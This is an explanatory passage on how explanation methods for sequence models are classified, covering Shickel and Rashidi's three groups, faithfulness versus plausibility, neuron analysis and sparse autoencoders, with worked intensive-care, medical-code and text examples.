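# How explanation methods for sequence models are classified: time series, text and medical codes

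## Sequence data, sequence models and what it means to explain them

A sequence model is a machine-learning model whose input is an ordered list of items, such as the words of a sentence, hourly readings from a bedside monitor, or a patient's diagnoses over years of hospital visits. Most current sequence models are neural networks, which turn input into output using a very large set of learned numbers called weights. A person could look at every weight and still not know why the network rated one patient as high-risk. Explanation methods try to show why in a form people can follow, such as a score for each word or a picture of the pattern that activates one part of the network.

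Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, reviewed more than 110 explanation methods for text models alone. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gathered more than 50 surveys of the wider field and had to merge their terms before comparing them. For sequences, Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, sorted methods by the kind of information they give the user: network analysis, sequential saliency or multivariate attribution. How well any such classification works depends partly on what the data look like and how the models process them.

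### Three kinds of sequence

The simplest case is a sentence, say a restaurant review: "The soup was good, not bad." Each position holds one word. (In practice most language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

A medical code sequence looks different. Hospitals record diagnoses, procedures and drugs as standard codes, and a patient's history becomes a list of visits with a handful of codes at each. In the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, a short history might run:

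- March 2012: 401.9 (high blood pressure)
- January 2013: 401.9, 250.00 (type 2 diabetes)
- February 2013: 786.05 (shortness of breath), 782.3 (swelling from retained fluid)

A model could estimate the patient's risk of heart failure from this list. RETAIN, one of the models in Shickel and Rashidi's review, performs this task. The visits are unevenly spaced, with a gap of ten months followed by a gap of one month.

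The third input is an intensive-care record, here an invented one, with three vital signs over six hours.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 82 | 84 | 83 | 97 | 112 | 118 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 124 | 122 | 121 | 110 | 96 | 88 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 97 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 95 |

Suppose a network takes in this record and returns a 70 per cent risk that the patient will die in hospital. A doctor who sees that number will want to know how the network arrived at it.

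*Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) defines a time series as an ordered set of *m* observations, each with *d* values. The series is univariate when *d* = 1 and multivariate when *d* is larger. The intensive-care record has *m* = 6 time steps and *d* = 3 variables (many authors call them "channels"), so an explanation could score each of the six hours, each of the three vital signs, or each of the eighteen values.

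The terms "univariate" and "multivariate" also apply to text and medical codes, though imperfectly. A sentence counts as univariate because it has one word at each position. A visit with several codes is multivariate, and software usually stores it as a long row of zeros and ones, with one place for every code in the catalogue. Inside a network, though, even a single word becomes an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers. These numbers are not variables in the way blood pressure is, because readers have no names for them.

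### How the models process a sequence

*A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2026) treats the three families of network that recur in the literature as the most widely adopted deep-learning designs for time series.

A recurrent network processes one time step at a time and summarizes the steps so far in a fixed-length list of numbers called the hidden state. At hour 4 the network combines the state from hour 3 with the three new measurements to compute a new state, and after hour 6 it computes the risk from the last state. In symbols, *h*<sub>t</sub> = *g*(*h*<sub>t−1</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>), where *x*<sub>t</sub> holds the measurements at hour *t* and *g* is the same learned function at every step. The common variants, the LSTM and the GRU, add learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each update. Information from hour 1 must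 pass through five more updates before it can affect the output, and in a long text the earliest words may have little effect.

A one-dimensional convolutional network slides short patterns, called filters, along the time axis. For example, a filter three hours wide with the weights −1, 0 and +1 subtracts the first heart rate in each three-hour window from the last. On hours 1 to 3 it gives 83 − 82 = 1, and moving along an hour at a time gives 13, 29 and 21. The filter responds to a rising heart rate, most strongly between hours 3 and 5. A real network learns its weights from data, applies many filters at once, gives each filter a separate row of weights for every variable, and stacks several such layers. Many designs then average each filter's responses over time (global average pooling), which here gives 16, and compute the prediction from the averages. The individual responses before averaging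 still show where in the sequence the pattern occurred.

A transformer processes all positions together. For each position, it computes an attention weight for every position it may draw on, then builds a new representation as the weighted sum of those positions' contents. Information from hour 1 can thus reach hour 6 without passing through the hours between. The weighted sum ignores order, so the model also uses a positional encoding, a list of numbers that marks each item's place in the sequence.

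*The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026) describes multivariate time series work drifting from recurrent and convolutional models towards transformers. In language, however, Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* that hybrids, which alternate recurrent layers with full-attention layers, now lead among the best openly released models. Three of the four hybrids they studied in detail have three or four recurrent layers for each full-attention layer. In these three, an explanation method that uses only full-attention weights would miss most of the layers that move information between positions.

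### Three distinctions that most surveys share

Post-hoc explanations come from a separate procedure applied to a finished model, while built-in explanations (which Theissler and colleagues call "ante-hoc") are part of the model's design. The standard example of a model with built-in explanations is a decision tree. It might first test whether blood pressure at hour 6 was below 90, then whether heart rate was above 110, and the path through these tests explains the output. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

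The second distinction is between local and global explanations. A local explanation covers one input, such as why the model estimated a patient's risk at 70 per cent. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, for instance that its risk estimates rise whenever blood pressure falls for three hours in a row.

Methods also differ in what they need from the model. A model-agnostic method such as LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on a neural network, a decision tree or proprietary software whose internals are hidden. A model-specific method works only on certain kinds of model. Grad-CAM, for example, computes its scores from derivatives inside the network, so it works only on classifiers that have them, mainly convolutional networks. Lyu and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction but call the two groups black-box and white-box.

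Some combinations of these distinctions are impossible. Theissler and colleagues note that a built-in explanation is always model-specific, since it can explain only the model it belongs to. The labels can also depend on how a model is used, as surrogate models show. A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate the one under study, such as a decision tree fitted to a network's outputs for ten thousand patients. As an explanation of the network, the tree is post-hoc, global and model-agnostic. If a hospital replaced the network with the tree, the same rules would be a built-in explanation.

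All of this describes how a method produces an explanation and how much that explanation covers, but not what the doctor receives. That might be a score for each hour, a score for blood pressure, or a description of what one memory cell in the network responds to.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people even if it misrepresents how the model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

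Suppose a method marks the falling blood pressure in hours 4 to 6 as the reason for the network's prediction of 70 per cent. An intensive-care doctor would find this explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network relied almost entirely on the heart rate. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For example, a method might mark the normal oxygen reading at hour 1, which looks absurd, because the network did rely on that reading after learning a chance pattern in its training data.

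Jacovi and Goldberg give a sharper, hypothetical case in which an explanation system highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, so the system would succeed in a study of user performance, even though its highlights are by design unrelated to how the model reached its answer. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still has to be verified, although people tend to trust built-in explanations by default.

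Lyu and colleagues distinguish between the information a model encodes and the information it uses. A translation model, for example, may encode the grammar of a sentence without using it to translate. So when a method looks inside a network and finds information in the hidden state, this does not establish that the prediction depends on that information.

Nobody can observe a network's "reasoning" directly and compare an explanation with it, so faithfulness has to be measured indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies, which make different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. One common proxy is erasure, which removes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. Lyu and colleagues find that most studies use a single test and that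 their results are often incompatible with one another. Jacovi and Goldberg had already rejected a yes-or-no verdict. They argued that every explanation simplifies, so one can always find an input on which it fails, and proposed asking instead how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

The gap between the two properties is probably widest for language models that explain their own predictions in prose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found such self-explanations persuasive even when the model's prediction was wrong.

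### Why sequences are harder to explain than images

In a sequence, neighbouring values depend on each other. Pagliaro and Anzalone (2026), in *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning*, take this as what sets time series apart from ordinary data, and the standard measure of it is autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with a copy of itself shifted by *k* steps:

ρ<sub>k</sub> = Cov(*y*<sub>t</sub>, *y*<sub>t−k</sub>) / Var(*y*<sub>t</sub>)

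For the six heart rates above, the usual sample estimate of autocorrelation at a shift of one hour is about 0.54, though with so few points this is only an illustration. Correlation between neighbouring values causes trouble for erasure. If the heart rate at hour 5 is removed, hours 4 and 6 still carry most of the same information, so the output may hardly change even though the network was using the value. Jacovi and Goldberg note that score maps over an input assume that its parts contribute independently, and that assumption fits a sequence like this one poorly.

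Variables also depend on each other. Falling blood pressure and a racing heart may reflect the same event, and an explanation method has to divide the importance between them. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) found cases in synthetic data where methods identified the right time steps but not the informative variables within them.

Order distinguishes sequences from images more than dependence does, since neighbouring pixels are also correlated. "The soup was bad, not good" has the same words as the earlier review but the opposite verdict. If the intensive-care table were reversed in time, the same eighteen numbers would describe a patient who is recovering. A doctor cannot tell from a high score on the last blood pressure reading whether 88 mattered because it is low or because the reading was 124 five hours before.

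An explanation also has to make sense to its reader, which is harder to achieve with a raw signal than with an image. Theissler and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that recognizes a rooster by its comb. Anyone can see whether that makes sense, but few people can judge an explanation that points to part of a raw signal. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) shows the problem in a network small enough to understand completely. The network sorts plain waves into two classes, one oscillating about once a second and the other about four times. It has two filters, one that passes only slow oscillations and one that passes only fast ones, and whichever filter responds decides the class. When the researchers scored each time point for its contribution, the scores rose and fell at regular intervals along the wave. When they scored frequencies instead, a single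 one stood out, at 1 or 4 hertz. The time-point scores were not false, since both sets describe the same function, but nobody could have guessed the mechanism from them.

That network was built by hand to demonstrate the point, but Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, found much the same in a trained network that classifies speakers as male or female from a single spoken digit. The scores were scattered across the waveform's peaks when plotted over time, but concentrated in the known pitch ranges of male and female voices when plotted over frequency. They show only one male and one female recording, so this is more an illustration than a test.

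Some sequence data are easier to read than others, however. Peter and colleagues give the example of the electrocardiogram, a raw signal that cardiologists read by eye, often by comparing several leads at once. Clinicians can read medical codes with the catalogue at hand. Everyone can read words, so the danger with text is more that an explanation merely sounds right. Most explanation methods were nonetheless developed around images. Peter and colleagues counted 51 methods across six software packages that support time series, and the developers of only 16 stated that they had designed them for such data.

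## The three groups and the question each answers

In their April 2020 review, Shickel and Rashidi counted 29 studies on text, 24 on time series, 13 on discrete sequences such as medical codes, and one on video. They were surprised to find so little work on video, given how widely researchers use deep learning on it.

They sort explanation methods by "the nature of the additional information" each one makes available. A model might predict a 70 per cent risk of death, and a method's group depends on what it adds to that prediction. Network analysis shows what the parts of the trained model respond to, sequential saliency shows which positions of one input mattered, and multivariate attribution shows how much each variable mattered, usually at each time step. How a method works matters only for sorting it into a subgroup, so attention weights can appear under two groups.

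### Lipton's split between transparency and post-hoc interpretation

The review builds on an older and broader division from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which argued that researchers used "interpretability" for several different ideas. Lipton sorted these ideas into two groups: transparency, which answers "how does the model work?", and post-hoc interpretation, which answers "what else can the model tell me?"

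Transparency can apply at three levels. A whole model is transparent if a person could work through every calculation from the input and the learned numbers in reasonable time (simulatability). Its parts are transparent if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree stands for "diastolic blood pressure over 150" (decomposability). The training procedure is transparent if, for example, one can prove that it always reaches the same solution, which is possible for linear models but not for deep networks (algorithmic transparency). Lipton did not consider any family of models automatically transparent, because a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

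Post-hoc interpretations extract useful information from a trained model without explaining how it works. This information can be a verbal justification, a picture of what the model has learned, a map of the input regions that most affect one output, or a list of similar cases. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) restates the contrast as the difference between explaining how a model functions and explaining how it behaved and why.

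Shickel and Rashidi describe network analysis as the more traditional kind of interpretability, which improves the transparency of the black box itself. But they say most methods for sequences are "decidedly post-hoc", because tracing an input through all of a deep network's calculations is so difficult that few have tried. Network analysis is therefore meant to provide transparency, Lipton's first aim, but largely uses post-hoc tools, his second category. For example, Lipton classifies one experiment as post-hoc visualization, in which researchers altered images to excite chosen nodes of a network until dog faces appeared. Shickel and Rashidi would call that maximum activation and classify it as network analysis. Neither classification is really a mistake, since Lipton had warned that his division was not absolute.

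*A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) had already divided post-hoc methods by the question they answer. One of its groups, for methods that address what the model has learned, as a whole or module by module, comes close to network analysis.

### The sixteen subgroups

Within each group, the review sorts methods by technique. It also records whether a technique requires a change to the model.

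| Group | Subgroup | What the technique does | Model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network analysis | Weight inspection | Reads the learned weights | No |
| | Maximum activation | Finds the inputs that excite a unit most | No |
| Sequential saliency | Class activation maps | Traces a convolutional network's filter responses back to positions | No |
| | Gradient-based saliency | Measures how a tiny change at each position would move the output | No |
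| | Attention | Reads the weight the model gives each position | Yes |
| | Perturbation and sensitivity | Alters the input and compares outputs | No |
| | Sequential masking | Learns which positions the model can do without | Yes |
| | Erasure | Sets words or internal values to zero | No |
| | Causality | Applies causal inference to hidden features | No |
| | Sequential decomposition | Isolates one phrase's share of the output | No |
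| | Timestep decay | Reads how strongly the model discounts each position | Yes |
| Multivariate attribution | Attention | Reads separate weights for time steps and variables | Yes |
| | Backwards neuron attribution | Passes the output back, layer by layer, to the inputs | No |
| | Feature decomposition | Keeps a separate internal state for each variable | Yes |
| | Feature decay | Reads how fast each variable's old values lose influence | Yes |
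| | Model approximation | Trains a simpler model to imitate the network | No |

The last column matters in practice because a hospital that has bought a finished risk model cannot add an attention layer to it. The hospital therefore cannot use the techniques in six of the sixteen rows. Three of those six are in multivariate attribution, which leaves only two techniques there for a finished model. Unlike the grouping by information, the column also shows which explanations are built-in. Explanations from attention layers and decay terms are built-in because those components are part of the model's design.

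Some techniques marked "no" still require access to the model's internals. Gradient-based saliency, for example, leaves the network unchanged but needs its derivatives, which a vendor may not share. The column also gives one answer for each subgroup, which hides some exceptions. Sequential masking is marked "yes", but Goh and colleagues, whose work on chemical formulas appears in that row, trained their mask on a finished network.

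### Three answers for one patient

Each group of methods would give the doctor different information about the intensive-care patient from earlier, whose heart rate rose as blood pressure fell and whose risk the network estimated at 70 per cent.

With network analysis, the doctor would learn how the network makes predictions in general. The analysis might show that one filter responds to a heart rate that climbs over three hours. It could also construct a class prototype, an artificial record that maximises the predicted risk, to show which features the network associates most strongly with dying. Neither result shows whether the filter contributed much to this patient's predicted risk of 70 per cent. Many of these methods describe patterns without linking those in a particular input to its output, so Shickel and Rashidi compare them to unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for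 patterns in data without being given the right answers.

Sequential saliency explains why the network made this prediction for this patient, which is the doctor's more immediate question. It might show that hours 5 and 6 mattered most and hours 1 to 3 hardly at all, but it cannot separate the three vital signs within those hours. For that the doctor needs multivariate attribution, which might give the scores below. The scores are invented and assume that the network predicts 10 per cent for a typical patient, which leaves 60 percentage points to explain.

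| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 9 | 28 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 20 | 31 |
| Oxygen saturation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

Sequential saliency gives the kind of answer shown in the bottom row. When scores add up this way, the full table determines the bottom row but not the reverse, so the two groups answer the same question at different resolutions. The coarser answer can also mislead. If a rapid heart rate had added eight points at hour 4 and the blood pressure had taken eight away, the hour would score zero even though the network used both readings.

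Network analysis differs more fundamentally from the other two groups because it explains the model, while they explain a single prediction. Adding up explanations of single predictions, like those in the table, does not produce a description of the filter.

The restaurant review, "The soup was good, not bad", has one word at each position, so multivariate attribution adds nothing to sequential saliency, which might give "good" the highest score. (Shickel and Rashidi do let a "variable" be a dimension of the model's internal representation, which would allow a score for each number in a word's embedding, but few readers could use such scores.) With the medical codes, sequential saliency might pick out the visit of February 2013, and multivariate attribution would also show whether the shortness of breath or the swelling weighed more.

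### The case for sorting by goal

Shickel and Rashidi call their scheme "goal-oriented" and defend it briefly. They suggest that practitioners need different things from an explanation depending on their field and task, and so will choose a method by what they want to find out. They also argue that "interpretability" is a poor basis for classification because it has no precise definition, and conclude that methods should be classified by the information they provide. Each step in this argument is reasonable but open to an objection.

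The right method depends on who is asking as well as what they want to find out. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, point out that a machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how variables depend on each other), while a layperson may be happier with a short list of weighted features. A doctor and an engineer could both ask which vital sign drove the prediction and need different methods to answer it. The scheme puts both methods in multivariate attribution, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. It is still a sensible first filter, because an explanation that answers the wrong question won't be useful in any format.

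Lipton makes the same complaint about the missing definition but draws a stricter conclusion. He writes that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition, and that authors who offer a post-hoc method should state a clear objective and show evidence that the method achieves it. Sorting methods by the information they provide partly meets this standard, because "shows which time steps mattered" is far more specific than "is interpretable". But "mattered" is still undefined. For one method it may mean that the output changes when the time step is removed, and for another that the model gave the time step a large attention weight. These can disagree, yet the scheme classifies both as sequential saliency.

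The most serious problem with classifying methods by their output is that it groups together two methods that produce identical-looking heat maps, even if only one is faithful to the network. Lipton warned that a post-hoc method tuned to satisfy its audience may give plausible but misleading explanations. In response to the complaint that post-hoc methods cannot be trusted, Shickel and Rashidi borrow Lipton's analogy to people, who cannot inspect one another's brains but still learn something useful from the reasons others give. This is a fair argument that post-hoc explanations are useful, but it does little to show that they are faithful. Lipton also uses human explanations to argue that stated reasons can mislead, noting that admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

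This does not show that another basis for sorting would do better, because faithfulness is hard to measure. Users can learn from the scheme what a method is meant to show, but they need separate evidence to judge whether it does.

### Had LIME reached sequences by 2020?

Near the end of the review, Shickel and Rashidi list techniques that they say nobody had yet explored or demonstrated on sequential data, though they saw no theoretical obstacle to doing so. LIME is the best known of these techniques.

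The paper that introduced LIME tested the method on text as well as images, but it is not a counterexample to the claim if "sequential" is read strictly, because the text classifiers ignored word order. Ribeiro and colleagues explained classifiers of book and DVD reviews, and for two simple classifiers whose workings they knew, LIME found more than 90 per cent of the words that affected the predictions. They also explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. Most of the classifiers took a bag of words, a record of which words occur without their order, and the remaining one averaged the words' embeddings. "The soup was good, not bad" and "The soup was bad, not good" would have been the same input to all of them.

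*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), which appeared more than two years before the review, contradicts this. It adapted LIME to recurrent and convolutional text networks because those networks take word order into account. The adapted method samples 3,000 runs of one to six consecutive words, instead of random sets of words, and fits its weighted sum to the network's outputs on those runs.

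Mishra, Sturm and Dixon had applied LIME to audio even earlier. Their October 2017 paper, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*, used it on three systems that detect singing. For two of them, a decision tree and a random forest (a collection of many such trees), they cut one-second excerpts into ten segments and scored each segment. In one excerpt the singer was present only for the first 400 milliseconds, yet two of the tree's three most influential segments came later, when only instruments were playing. The tree had scored 71.4 per cent accuracy, and the explanations suggested that it had partly learned to detect the attack of instrumental notes. Both models used summary statistics that discard most of the order within the second, so they are weak counterexamples. For the third system, a convolutional network, they scored blocks of time and frequency.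 This network is a deep model of a sequence, although its input, a spectrogram, is laid out much like an image.

For time series proper, the gap existed until shortly before the review. In November 2019, Guilleme, Termier and colleagues presented LEFTIST in *Agnostic local explanation for time series classification* as the first explainer that works with any time series classifier, noting that LIME and the related SHAP already existed for tables, images and text. According to TSInterpret's documentation page *LEFTIST*, the method adapts LIME by scoring segments of fixed length and position. In January 2020, Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020), in *Doctor XAI*, explained black-box classifiers of patient histories using the order of events and a medical ontology, a structured catalogue of how conditions relate. Their method is model-agnostic and handles medical sequences, a combination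 the review also described as missing, though it is not a version of LIME.

The claim as stated was slightly wrong. In 2022, *LIMESegment* still called LIME for time series under-explored and treated basic questions as open, such as how to divide a series into pieces and how to alter them realistically.

The omission matters little for the three groups, because LIME's output fits them easily. Scores for words or segments are sequential saliency, and scores for each vital sign at each hour would be multivariate attribution. LIME is harder to place in a subgroup. It alters the input and compares outputs, which the review classifies under sequential saliency, but it also fits a simpler model to the network, which the review classifies under multivariate attribution.

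## Network analysis: what the parts of a model respond to

Shickel and Rashidi define network analysis as examining a neuron, a layer or a larger region of a trained network. The activation *a*<sub>u</sub>(*x*) is the number that unit *u* produces when the network processes input *x*. Network analysis keeps the unit fixed and varies *x*, so a result such as "this filter responds to a rising heart rate" is the same for every patient.

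### Reading the weights

The simplest technique, weight inspection, is to plot the learned weights and look at them. Researchers mostly do this for the first layer, where each weight multiplies a raw value. For example, the weights −1, 0 and +1 show that the heart-rate filter measures a rise over three hours. A weight in the second layer can't be interpreted this directly because it multiplies the output of another unit.

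Lasko, Denny and Levy (2013), in *Computational Phenotype Discovery Using Unsupervised Feature Learning*, inspected a network trained on uric acid levels from 4,368 patients with gout or acute leukaemia. The blood tests were hours to years apart, so the researchers fitted a continuous curve to each patient's results. They cut the curves into 30-day pieces and trained an autoencoder, a network that turns its input into a different set of numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Each of the 100 first-layer units has weights that can be plotted as a curve over 30 days. Some of these curves sloped steadily up or down, some had a sudden step, and others had one or more brief bumps.

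The plots were easy to read but also easy to over-interpret. Sixteen units were nearly identical uphill ramps and sixteen were nearly identical downhill ones. Lasko and colleagues attributed this to their training penalty, which favoured units with low average activity. Ramps occur in most 30-day pieces, so spreading their detection over sixteen units reduced the penalty. The number of units that detect a pattern is therefore poor evidence of how much the pattern matters. The units also reinforced and cancelled one another when the network rebuilt a curve, so a plot of one unit does not show its role in the rebuilt curve.

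Lasko and colleagues trained this autoencoder without using the diagnoses, although Shickel and Rashidi describe it as one for classifying gout and leukaemia. They then passed its features to a separate, simple classifier, which reached an AUC of 0.972 (a measure of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.974 using features designed by an expert and 0.932 using only each patient's average level. The ramps and bumps help to rebuild the data, but the plots do not show which of them separate gout from leukaemia.

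Mehrabi, Sohn and colleagues (2015) did something similar with medical codes in *Temporal Pattern and Association Discovery of Diagnosis Codes Using Deep Learning*. They laid out each patient's history as a grid, with diagnosis codes as rows and years as columns, and trained a deep Boltzmann machine, a network that learns which inputs tend to occur together. Each first-layer unit has one weight for every cell of the grid, so its weights can be shown as a heat map with the same layout. A unit with large weights on high blood pressure in one year and diabetes in the next would represent a progression from one to the other. According to Shickel and Rashidi, the heat maps showed commonalities between codes and trends related to chronic disease. This network also was not trained to predict a diagnosis, so the heat maps have the same limitation as the uric acid curves.

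### Finding what excites a unit

For deeper layers, researchers can look for the inputs that produce a unit's highest activation. Lasko and colleagues did this for their second layer, where they showed each unit through the 100 pieces of real data that excited it most. In symbols, the search through a dataset *D* is

*x*\* = arg max<sub>x ∈ D</sub> *a*<sub>u</sub>(*x*)

and in practice people examine the top ten or hundred inputs and try to name what they have in common.

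The best-known examples come from text. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, then coloured each character of a passage by the value of one memory cell. One cell tracked the length of a line, starting high and falling with each character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks or code comments, and the value of another rose with the depth of indentation. The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although the training procedure could not directly learn dependencies longer than 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on short quotations and generalize to longer ones. They show a selection of cells from their best networks, so the paper establishes that readable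 cells exist but not how common they are.

Researchers have also examined what parts of a network respond to in time series. Shickel and Rashidi describe a network trained on drivers' GPS tracks, in which individual neurons responded to turns, changes of speed and possibly GPS failures. Detecting a response to GPS failures would be useful, because a model that relies on equipment faults may fail with better equipment.

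Instead of searching real data, one can generate an input from scratch. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for image classifiers with a method they credit to Erhan and colleagues (2009). For a class *c* with score *S*<sub>c</sub>, they looked for

*x*\* = arg max<sub>x</sub> [ *S*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) − λ‖*x*‖² ]

The procedure, called gradient ascent, starts from an input of zeros and computes how a small change in each value would affect the expression in brackets. It then moves every value slightly in the direction that increases the expression, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed. The penalty λ‖*x*‖², a constant times the sum of the squared input values, keeps those values small.

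The heart-rate filter shows why the penalty is needed. Heart rate is measured here as the difference from its average, and the filter's response to three consecutive hours is *x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>. Without a penalty, the procedure would increase *x*<sub>3</sub> and decrease *x*<sub>1</sub> without limit. With λ = 0.05, it settles at −10, 0 and +10, a heart rate that rises from ten beats below average to ten above. The result doesn't represent a typical patient, because the filter determines only its shape and λ sets its size.

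Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Motif Dashboard*, generated inputs for networks that read DNA. The task was to decide whether a particular transcription factor, a protein that helps to regulate genes, binds somewhere in a sequence of 101 letters. Such proteins tend to bind at short patterns called motifs, and for 57 of the proteins a public database listed motifs that biologists already knew. The generated sequence matched a known motif for 19 of the 57 with a convolutional network, for 11 with a recurrent one, and for 13 with a network that combined the two designs. (Their formula has a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward ever larger values. This is presumably a slip, since they describe the method as similar to that of Simonyan and colleagues.)

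The combined network was the most accurate of the three (mean AUC 0.925, against 0.902 for the convolutional network), but it produced fewer recognizable motifs. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that it also uses relationships between motifs, which would not appear as one clean pattern. Their comparison with the database measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a sequence matches no known motif, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the network relies on something else.

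An input generated for a whole class, such as "binding site" or "dies in hospital", is a class prototype. It may seem odd to count this as network analysis, since the class is what the model predicts. But the network computes the score for each class in one unit of its last layer, and Simonyan and colleagues describe their method as maximizing that neuron. A class prototype is therefore maximum activation applied to the last layer. (Other methods pick a typical real record to serve as the prototype.)

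### Units with several meanings

These techniques are most useful when each unit has one meaning, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Shickel and Rashidi note that in the higher layers, meaning lies in groups of neurons rather than in individual ones.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show that naming a neuron after the inputs that activate it most can be badly misleading. BERT is a transformer that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher with only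 one of these datasets would have confidently given the neuron a name that depended on the dataset.

Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons but in only 14 per cent of the random sets. However, each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Annotators also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons. A coherent list of top sentences is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a natural part of the network.

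Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT represents sentences and how the datasets differ. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other. The datasets also occupy separate regions of the space of possible sentences, so each has a different cluster of sentences at the far end of a given direction. In about a quarter of the neuron-word pairs they tested within a dataset, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4 per cent of pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia question set.

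Their main experiment covers the last layer of one model, and they checked two earlier layers only informally. The problem may also be smaller for some kinds of neuron. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that neurons that promote one particular next word behave more consistently across contexts. That study drew its examples from a varied corpus, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. Using varied data also seems sensible in medicine, where a unit labelled from one hospital's intensive-care records could respond to something quite different in another hospital's.

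### Sparse autoencoders

One reply to this objection is that neurons are the wrong parts to examine. A network could represent a concept as a direction, a particular mixture of activity across many neurons. If only a few concepts are present at once, the network can use more directions than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Each neuron then helps represent several concepts, so it appears to have several meanings. Random directions also look meaningful, so it is hard to find the ones the network actually uses.

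A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find them automatically. It is a small extra network trained on the activations of one layer of the model under study, which itself does not change. Given a list of activations *x*, it computes a list of features *f*, usually longer than *x*, and rebuilds *x* from them:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*),  *x̂* = *Df* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of *D* is the direction that belongs to one feature. In the version used by *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026), training minimizes

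*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second, a constant times the sum of the feature values, pushes most features to zero.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three things about a patient: falling blood pressure as the direction (1, 0), a rising heart rate as (0, 1), and a disconnected sensor as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for both falling blood pressure and a disconnected sensor, so its top inputs would include two unrelated kinds of record. If one patient's activations are (1.2, 1.6), an autoencoder with these three directions could rebuild them exactly as either 1.2 of falling blood pressure plus 1.6 of rising heart rate, or 2 of disconnected sensor. The feature values add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty favours the disconnected sensor alone.

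The penalty also builds in the assumption that explanations with few features are better. Because of this, the autoencoder would still indicate a disconnected sensor even if this patient really did have falling blood pressure and a rising heart rate.

Many autoencoders now control the number of active features directly. *Glyph* (2026), a system for clinical data, has 8,192 features. For each patient, it keeps only the *K* largest feature values and sets the rest to zero.

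The most influential results concern language models. According to *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), Bricken and colleagues (2023) separated the activations of a language model layer into features that each have one meaning, and Templeton and colleagues (2024) extended the method to models in commercial use.

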